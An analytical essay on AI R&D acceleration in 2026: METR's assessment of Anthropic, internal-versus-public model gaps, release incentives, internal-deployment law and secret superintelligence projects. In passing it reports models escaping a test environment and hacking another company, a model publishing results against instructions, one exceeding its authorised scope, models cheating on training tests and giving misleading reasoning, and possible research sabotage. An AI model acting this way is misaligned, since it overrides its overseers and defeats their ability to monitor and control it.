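METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence about a single developer. It examines whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

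METR worked on its estimate from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. According to thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys and internal forecasts, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

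For the main calculation, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, to compare how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most of the company's employees. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that month as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

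Other versions of the calculation give different answers:

| Calculation | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's estimate in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's estimates under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to the newer, unreleased models that METR included. Those models also make a single jump with Mythos a less likely explanation.

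The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first would make the acceleration look too large. For example, if scores seemed to rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, growth would seem to have become 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier models had really improved by 13.5 points a year, the correct figure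 would be 1.4.

From all its evidence, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted this judgement, but some disagreed. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and much progress comes from more compute.

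METR says its estimate of the acceleration may be too low if the most recent increases in some growth rates continue, if further automation speeds up research, or if AECI misses some of the models' real-world effects. It says the estimate may be too high if causes other than AI matter more than it thinks, if AECI gives too much weight to tasks with checkable answers, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow.

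Anthropic's estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from that report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models available in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

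Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where the redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

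The missing evidence probably doesn't all support the same conclusion. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A reader who trusts METR has good reason to believe that Anthropic's progress sped up, but much less reason to believe that it sped up by a factor of 2 rather than 1.5.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

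METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Research acceleration, meaning progress with AI divided by progress without it, also depends on how much faster the company's progress has become. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the additional unit, and the company would make 1.2 units a year without AI. Research acceleration would then be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, it would be about 1.2 if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 2.1 if progress were 3 times as fast.

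METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they try far more of them. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

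In a footnote to his post, Pachocki instead attributes OpenAI's acceleration, a steep fall in log-perplexity during 2026, mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Both accounts may be right. OpenAI's figure covers pretraining, while AECI also reflects reinforcement learning and everything else that improves a finished model's test scores. AI may be more useful for preparing thousands of training tasks than for finding a better pretraining method. The companies could also be at different stages. But both attributions rest on judgement, so a sudden improvement in one company's models isn't enough to show that AI has begun to drive its own development.

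Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's value in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

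Even if the staff were right about a twelvefold gain, METR's estimate could also be right. If 55% of the work that determines progress became 12 times faster with AI and the rest took as long as before, overall progress would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12), or about 2. Training runs, waiting for compute and deciding what to try next could easily account for the other 45%.

There are good reasons to treat such polls with caution. In another survey, METR (2026) found that people estimated AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) had also concluded, in its review of an earlier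 Anthropic risk report, that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and question framing.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of this code, and engineers direct and review it. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

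Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used standard economic models to estimate how an eightfold increase in code affects research productivity. Under every model, he estimated that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of research still needs the same mix of code and other work, even instant coding would only double the amount of research and code. A researcher who produces eight times as much code must be using more code for each finding or using code to replace some of the other work. One of Kwa's readers suggested a version of the first explanation, in which people can test more ideas with less effort but come up with good ideas about as often as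 before. In that case, the amount of code would rise far more than the amount of useful research.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would run at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A larger gain would have to come from help with the work that people still lead.

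thezvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Two measurements six months apart can't tell us the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% would reach 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points would reach 50% in October 2026, but its last few per cent could take much longer if the remaining tasks were the hardest.

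Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR found no evidence of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it says it isn't confident in this conclusion.

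## How far ahead of public AI are the models inside the laboratories?

METR's evidence of acceleration comes partly from models that Anthropic's customers have never used. A developer's internal lead is the time between when the company has a capability and when the public can use a comparable one. Every company tests its products before selling them, so a lead of a few weeks or months is normal. Under the separate-project view, the lead will become much longer.

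### From a small lead to a large one

The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* reports that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a 2024 interview that the models in the company's laboratories were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". The Decoder concluded that OpenAI's products were unlikely to improve greatly soon, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, thought the remark confirmed that such models had reached a plateau. But that December, OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4o on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

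Murati also spoke at a time when the lead was likely to be small. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4o and had just begun training its next frontier models. If a company finishes a new model every six months and tests each one for three months before release, it has a finished model better than its products for only half the year, so two employees speaking a few months apart could correctly give opposite answers.

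By late 2026, people inside the companies were describing the gap very differently. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Neither Murati nor Mills's sources put a number on the gap, so we can't tell from their statements how much it grew.

*Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports AECI scores from METR's assessment for three Anthropic models: 178.6 for the unreleased Model 4, 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of a public model. The record on the ordinary ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year. If AECI points are about the same size, Model 4's lead is a little over three months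 of progress at that rate, or less than two months if Anthropic was moving twice as fast.

Users would notice even a gap of 4.1 points. On a benchmark where Opus 5.5 scores 50%, Model 4 would score 69% under the ECI's S-shaped curve if the steepness k is 0.2, and 84% if k is 0.4. If a job requires success on three such tasks, Opus 5.5 would complete it 13% of the time and Model 4 would complete it 33% to 59% of the time.

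Still, three months of progress is less than "far more powerful" suggests. Mills's sources may have meant models newer than Model 4, OpenAI's models, or abilities that the index doesn't capture well. AECI may also understate the gap, since 新智元 says that existing tests can barely measure Model 4's abilities. No comparable score exists for OpenAI's internal models in 2024, so the lead in ability may have grown much less than the descriptions imply.

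Laboratories can also use a model more heavily than the public can. thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford's claim that AI companies use their own AI with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. The figure is loose, but a company that can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem may solve it when a customer with the same model can't. This advantage would remain even if the company released every model as soon as it was ready.

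### What the dates show

The most direct way to measure the lead would be to compare the dates on which a model finished training, went to selected users and went on general sale. No model from 2026 has a complete public record:

| Model | Training finished, or first known internal use | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased 2022 (Anthropic) | 2022, month unknown | None known | None by 5 November 2026 |
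| Claude Mythos Preview | About 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None known; its successor Fable 5 on 9 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Unknown | Mythos 5: 9 June 2026, the date of its system card | Fable 5: 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Unknown | Mythos 5.1: unknown | Fable 5.1: 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown; in internal use by 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Planned for the following days; exact date unknown |
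| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown; in internal tests by 28 September 2026 | None known | Planned for October 2026, then shelved |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | None known | None by 5 November 2026 |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | August–September 2026 | None known | None by 5 November 2026 |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | September–October 2026 | None known | None by 5 November 2026 |

The dates for Anthropic's four unreleased models come from METR's assessment, as reported by The Indian Express. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the source is a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed on 28 September. OpenAI shelved the model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

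Selected users got Mythos Preview six weeks after its training ended, and the public got Fable 5 nine weeks after that, so the lead for this line of models was about 15 weeks. OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra on 7 August, so staff had that model at least 27 days before the first customers did.

Anthropic had kept Model 2 to itself for 14 to 18 weeks when METR published its assessment. Its lead may have been shorter, because the public can get the same abilities from another model. If Opus 5.5 was as good as Model 2, the lead that Model 2 gave Anthropic ended on 22 September. The clearest example is Unreleased 2022, which Anthropic has withheld for about four years but which presumably gives it no lead, since anyone can now use far better models.

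Models also change between their first internal use and their release. The post *cyber lack of security and ai governance* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a substantial gap between the early Mythos Preview it first examined and the final version. Some abilities that selected users got in April may not have existed in February. If so, counting from the earliest version would overstate the lead.

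Outsiders also learn about models late. On 5 November, METR published its review of the risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Anthropic had finished Models 3 and 4 in the meantime. As Brinsa points out, a model can be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

It is hard to tell which model a document describes, because different sources use different names. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August report covers two internal models, called Agent Model 1 and Agent Model 2. METR uses different codenames, and The Indian Express reports that METR understood Anthropic's staff to use other names still. Anthropic's Agent Model 2 may or may not be the same system as METR's Model 2.

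### Fable and Mythos

A company can also sell a model to the public with some of its abilities restricted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic published one system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for both. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to selected users, and it did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

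A developer can add safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by running a second program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Neither method has to make the underlying model less capable. Anthropic said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced requests about breaking into computers, while a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

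A laboratory's lead over public AI can be zero for one ability and open-ended for another in the same model, so there may be no single answer to whether the best system is on sale. A programmer fixing an ordinary website might never notice the difference between Fable and Mythos, but a security researcher who needed a working attack on a network would notice it at once.

The pairing mostly fits the gradual view. The restricted system came from the same training as the product, so Anthropic didn't need a secret project to make it. The restricted version also didn't stay ahead in general ability. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and three weeks later Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, which scored two AECI points higher than Mythos 5.1. But AECI measures overall ability, so Mythos 5.1 could still have been more useful for the tasks that Fable's safeguards block.

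But a company that controls access in this way can also reduce it quickly, just by changing which requests it blocks. In 2026, the main concerns were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. If developers instead blocked help with training new AI models, universities and smaller rivals would lose the ability that matters most for catching up, while the developers kept it.

Models 2, 3 and 4 have no known public counterparts. Fable and Mythos show that civilian and restricted systems can be the same technology, but we can't infer from them how often that will be true of the best models.

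### Reasons to withhold a model

The most obvious reason is safety. Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, but offers much less protection against employees, thieves and the model itself. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how an employee with access to an unrestricted model could use it for an attack or pass it to a foreign government. A model could also quietly sabotage research it was helping with, for example by altering figures or hiding inconvenient results. Several security incidents in 2026 involved models that the public couldn't use. If developers can't control a model, they have nearly as much reason to stop using it themselves as to stop selling it.

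Serving a model to customers also takes compute. If a new model needs ten times as much compute per answer, chips that answered ten million requests an hour can now answer only one million. The developer could charge ten times as much, or use the large model's answers to train a smaller one and sell that. In the second case, the best model would stay inside the company for ordinary commercial reasons, and customers would still get a steadily improving product.

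Rivals can learn from a released model too, by training their own systems on its answers and by seeing what is possible. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping other developers, and McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat, also called the details commercially sensitive. Rivals learn less from a released model than they would from a description of how it was made, but they can study it for as long as it stays on sale.

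Use in research may become the strongest reason to withhold a model, because a model that speeds up AI research helps its owner most if competitors don't have it. According to Transformer, OpenAI increased the share of its compute devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. When OpenAI temporarily withdrew an internal model over safety concerns, an employee known as Roon praised the company for doing so "at expense to internal acceleration". Staff had evidently come to depend on the unreleased model.

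### Reasons to release it

Companies release models mainly for revenue, and how strong a reason that is depends on the competition. Suppose a company's best product is three ECI points better than any rival's, and its internal model is four points better than that product. The company can hold back the internal model without losing many customers, because no rival offers a better product. If a rival then releases a product two points better than the company's, customers have a reason to switch, and the company can win them back by releasing its internal model. Close competition therefore tends to shorten internal leads, while a developer that is well ahead can maintain a longer one.

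Investors usually want sales as well, and Anthropic now has public shareholders. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* cites a Yahoo Finance report that the company's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on 24 November, the day Mills's article appeared. One morning's trading can't show that the article caused the fall. A company that announced an end to releases of its best models would have to explain to shareholders how it would keep growing.

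Customers also use models in ways that employees don't think of, so releasing a model uncovers failures and provides information for training the next one. A large company can get some of this information from its own staff, especially for programming and AI research, but it would learn less about how the model handles a hospital's records or a small shop's accounts. A model that was never released might become excellent at research while improving more slowly at everything else.

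Famous products help companies recruit, because researchers like to work on systems that people use. But companies can now impress potential recruits and investors without releasing anything. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a model that nobody outside the company could buy. Mills reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians, with the help of an unreleased Claude model, has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

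According to The Decoder, Murati said in 2024 that releasing AI as it developed would help people understand what it could do and prepare for more advanced systems. That works only if the public versions are reasonably close to the internal ones. People who have used only last year's version may prepare for the wrong abilities.

Most of these reasons for release require a company to sell a competitive model, but none requires it to sell its best model immediately, so it can keep a better one for itself. An internal lead of a few months therefore seems stable even in a competitive market. A lead of several years would be much harder to maintain unless the company was far ahead of its rivals, had agreed with them to hold back, or had a government paying for the work.

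### The debate over internal-only models

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal deployment, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The article cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the discussions.

According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The sources gave two technical reasons. First, more capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning. Second, researchers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but some advanced models showed less of it or gave misleading explanations.

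OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither company says it will stop releasing frontier models.

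Two dozen sources make it likely that the debate is real, but they are much weaker evidence of how many employees share these fears, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. IBTimes UK notes that the employees who accuse executives of putting profit first are unnamed, and that executives don't answer that accusation. It also reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has called for the public to hear directly from these employees. Testimony from named people about particular models would make the claims much easier to assess.

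Some insiders favour a compromise, which Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes as offering advanced AI through business, scientific and mathematical applications without giving the public the full model. A mathematician might submit a problem and receive a proof, but could not give the model any other instructions. This would resemble Drexler's picture of AI as a set of services, though a single general model would do the work. The company would still earn revenue, and the economy would still benefit from frontier AI, but only for uses the company had approved.

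### Laws that begin with release

Laws often regulate products when companies put them on the market, so these laws can miss what happens inside an AI company.

Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026 and hadn't released it by 5 November. A law requiring developers to publish safety tests before selling a model would have required nothing of the company for at least 14 weeks, even though its unreleased models were already speeding up the development of their successors. If Anthropic never sold Model 2, it would never have to publish the tests.

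A law could also cover the version of a model on sale but miss its other versions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. According to Transformer, the models included versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. Researchers often remove guardrails to measure what a model can do. A regulator that had examined only the public version would have tested protections that the internal versions didn't have.

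Three American states have passed laws that mention internal use, though their requirements are weak. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Neither sets a minimum standard for safety measures. Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will only check that a company follows its own safety plan and won't assess the plan's quality.

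California also requires the largest developers to report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where a single adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. If a report describes something alarming, the adviser can alert the attorney general, but according to Transformer, not even the governor can use this law to make the company act.

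Incident reporting has gaps too. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought the July break-in would probably not count as a reportable incident under any of the three laws. In a separate case, an unreleased OpenAI model published its benchmark results online against instructions. OpenAI voluntarily withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

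Reporting every three months may also be too slow. Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months, so a model could finish training, help build its successor and be out of date before the next report was due.

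## Could superintelligence come from a separate, secret project?

Anthropic and OpenAI build their unreleased models with the same staff, chips and methods as their products. A more radical possibility is that superintelligence will come from an organisation that doesn't sell AI. A government could set one up, a company could refuse to sell anything until it succeeds, or somebody could take over commercial developers' data centres and researchers. Any such project would need money, chips, electricity and talented people, and would have to hide its work from rivals.

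### A new government project

The best-known forecast of a government project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In Situational Awareness (2024), he expected AI to shock Washington much as Covid did in the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed the threat until the last moment and Congress then spent over 10% of national output within weeks. Scientists would gradually agree that superintelligence was close, and then an AI might hack critical systems on its own, or investigators might find Chinese spies in the leading laboratories. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 a few hundred researchers would be working at a secure site with a trillion-dollar cluster of chips.

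Aschenbrenner's main argument is that models could be stolen. He thinks no start-up can protect a model's parameters from a determined foreign intelligence service, and anyone who copies the parameters has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to secure. If China has penetrated the laboratories, a government that recruited its researchers from them would risk recruiting spies.

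In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. MeriTalk reports that this was the top of its 32 recommendations. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* reports that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategies.

Both proposals build on existing work. Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", perhaps under contracts like those Boeing has with the Pentagon. The project might be secret, but it would continue the companies' work under new management.

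Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run such a project could afford. They supposed that the government would spend the same share of output as the Apollo programme did at its peak, or about $244 billion a year, for three years. The size of the run is then:

calculations = dollars spent on chips × calculations per second per dollar × seconds × share of full speed achieved

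They assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware, that chips would improve by 30% a year, that the run would last 100 days at 40% of full speed, and that lower-precision arithmetic would double the number of calculations. This gave a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. They also estimated that pooling most of the AI chips in the United States would provide the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations.

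The overall estimate was that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the compute used for Grok 3, the largest run at the time. It would put the project roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, while New York City uses 5.7 on average. Berg and Ho didn't expect electricity to be the main obstacle. Gas-fired plants planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, and the Defense Production Act allows the government to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho were more worried about a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the chip supply, and about the time developers need for trial runs at intermediate sizes.

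A government project of this size might not be far ahead of the private sector. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the leading AI company alone would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. That figure includes power for serving customers, whereas Berg and Ho's estimate covers a single training run, so the two aren't directly comparable. But if the forecast is roughly right, a government starting from scratch would spend years reaching a scale that a company would have reached by then anyway.

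### Companies already outspend the Manhattan Project

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output. The same share today would be about $122 billion a year. This is much more than the project's entire cost adjusted for inflation, because the economy has grown so much since the 1940s. Share of output is the better measure of how great an effort the country made.

Private companies now invest on a greater scale than the Manhattan Project did. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by Tom's Hardware's count. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, had by itself planned to invest roughly the same share of national output each year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

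Customers provide part of the money. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $12.3 billion, including staff pay in shares, so it depended on investors for most of its spending. Public shareholders have become another source of funds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, expected Anthropic to list on the stock market on 19 November, soon after it released Claude Fable 5.2.

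| | Amount | Relative to the Manhattan Project's peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year, as a share of today's output | $122 billion | 1 |
| Apollo programme, peak year, as a share of today's output | $244 billion | 2 |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion | 5.9 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, second quarter of 2026 × 4 | $73 billion | 0.6 |

The $725 billion overstates what any one AI project gets, because the four companies compete with one another, build some of their data centres abroad, and also spend on things other than AI. Still, a government would need almost 5% of American output to spend twice as much as they do. In 1942 the American government could outspend everyone else on nuclear fission with a much smaller share, because hardly anyone else was spending on it.

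A government project separate from the AI companies would have to compete with them for the same chips, and its orders would raise the price for both. Aschenbrenner's project avoids this problem by absorbing the companies.

### What the Genesis Mission funds

The United States has a government AI programme called the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text of that order, describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy leads the programme and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

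The mission's central product is a computing platform that gives researchers access to the government's scientific data. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* explains that the order also provides for new foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. A very ambitious version of this work could resemble an attempt to build superintelligence, so the grants are a better guide to what the programme is doing.

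In July 2026 the department chose its first 278 projects, with $293 million available. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

Twelve larger awards followed in October, worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. One project will simulate a fusion device called SPARC, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and others will help scientists design enzymes and run particle accelerators. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives all this the new label "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", although several of the projects still have "AI" in their titles.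 All twelve apply AI to particular scientific problems, and none aims to build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

The budget is also far too small. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help. Each year, Berg and Ho's national project would cost almost fifty times what the agencies have committed. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work.

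Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". He also disputes reports that his office is diverting money from other research to pay for it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A government secretly spending Manhattan Project sums on superintelligence could presumably also fund its public programme well enough to avoid this dispute.

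Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, will work on classified AI and advanced model capabilities as part of the mission. Outsiders can't rule out a more ambitious project there. But Anthropic and Nvidia are among the mission's partners, so the government appears to rely on commercial technology for at least some of its needs.

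### A company that sells nothing until it succeeds

A company can also try to build superintelligence without selling weaker systems first. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 to do this. The founders' plan, which they called "scale in peace", was to have one goal and one product, with no revenue targets to distract them.

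Investors have been willing to fund such a project. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that SSI had raised more than $7 billion by July 2026 and was worth $32 billion, without having released a notable model or research paper. This is good evidence that a developer can go without customers for at least two years.

However, SSI has much less money than the leading developers. OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter was larger than the total SSI had raised. If the aim were to train the largest model with known methods, SSI would have almost no chance.

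Sutskever is betting on new methods instead. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI had an age of research until 2020, then an age of scaling until 2025, and was now returning to research (机器之心, *Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026). He thinks today's models generalise far worse than people do, and that more data and compute won't produce another leap like those of the past decade.

Even so, SSI wants much more compute. In July 2026, Nvidia invested in the company and agreed to supply chips that would increase its computing capacity about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Until then, SSI had trained its systems on Google's chips, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026).

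The deal also reduced SSI's secrecy, because Nvidia first got what it called rare access to the company's research. A supplier about to commit billions of dollars will want to know what it is paying for, and Nvidia also sells chips to most of SSI's rivals. Employees who leave also take knowledge with them. Gross, then chief executive, left in 2025 to join Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

SSI has just over 50 employees, so it can keep secrets much more easily than a large company, but it can also try fewer ideas. If the decisive idea were equally likely to occur to any of 5,000 researchers worldwide, a team of 50 would have a 1% chance of having it first. Sutskever's investors must believe that his team is far better than average, which is plausible because he helped create AlexNet and led research at OpenAI.

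Sutskever has become less committed to the original plan. In the conversation with Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He also said SSI might release something earlier if timelines are long. His reasons have little to do with revenue, but the public would still use weaker systems before the strongest one arrives, much as in Christiano's picture.

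Investors may be pushing in the same direction. On 26 August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some of them were pressing for progress towards a product, and that one, Gavin Baker, expected SSI to launch its first language model within days. The model was rumoured to be able to keep learning after its training ended. SSI had not confirmed any of this, and rumours from a company's investors deserve some suspicion. But if SSI did release its first public model after about two years, it would suggest that even very patient investors prefer to see intermediate results.

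### Taking over what the companies have built

A government in a hurry would do better to take over existing data centres than to build new ones. Berg and Ho estimate that combining American AI compute under one organisation would give it four to five times as much as the largest developer has, equivalent to about a year of normal growth. The government could do this in months if the companies cooperated, since the chips would already be running.

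This estimate implies that the largest developer has a fifth to a quarter of the total compute. If it has a fifth, and the government took 20% of every company's chips, the government's project would have as much compute as the largest developer had before, but only 1.25 times what that developer would have left. To have four times as much as the largest remaining developer, the government would need to take about 44% of everyone's chips. Customers would notice when answers became slow or expensive.

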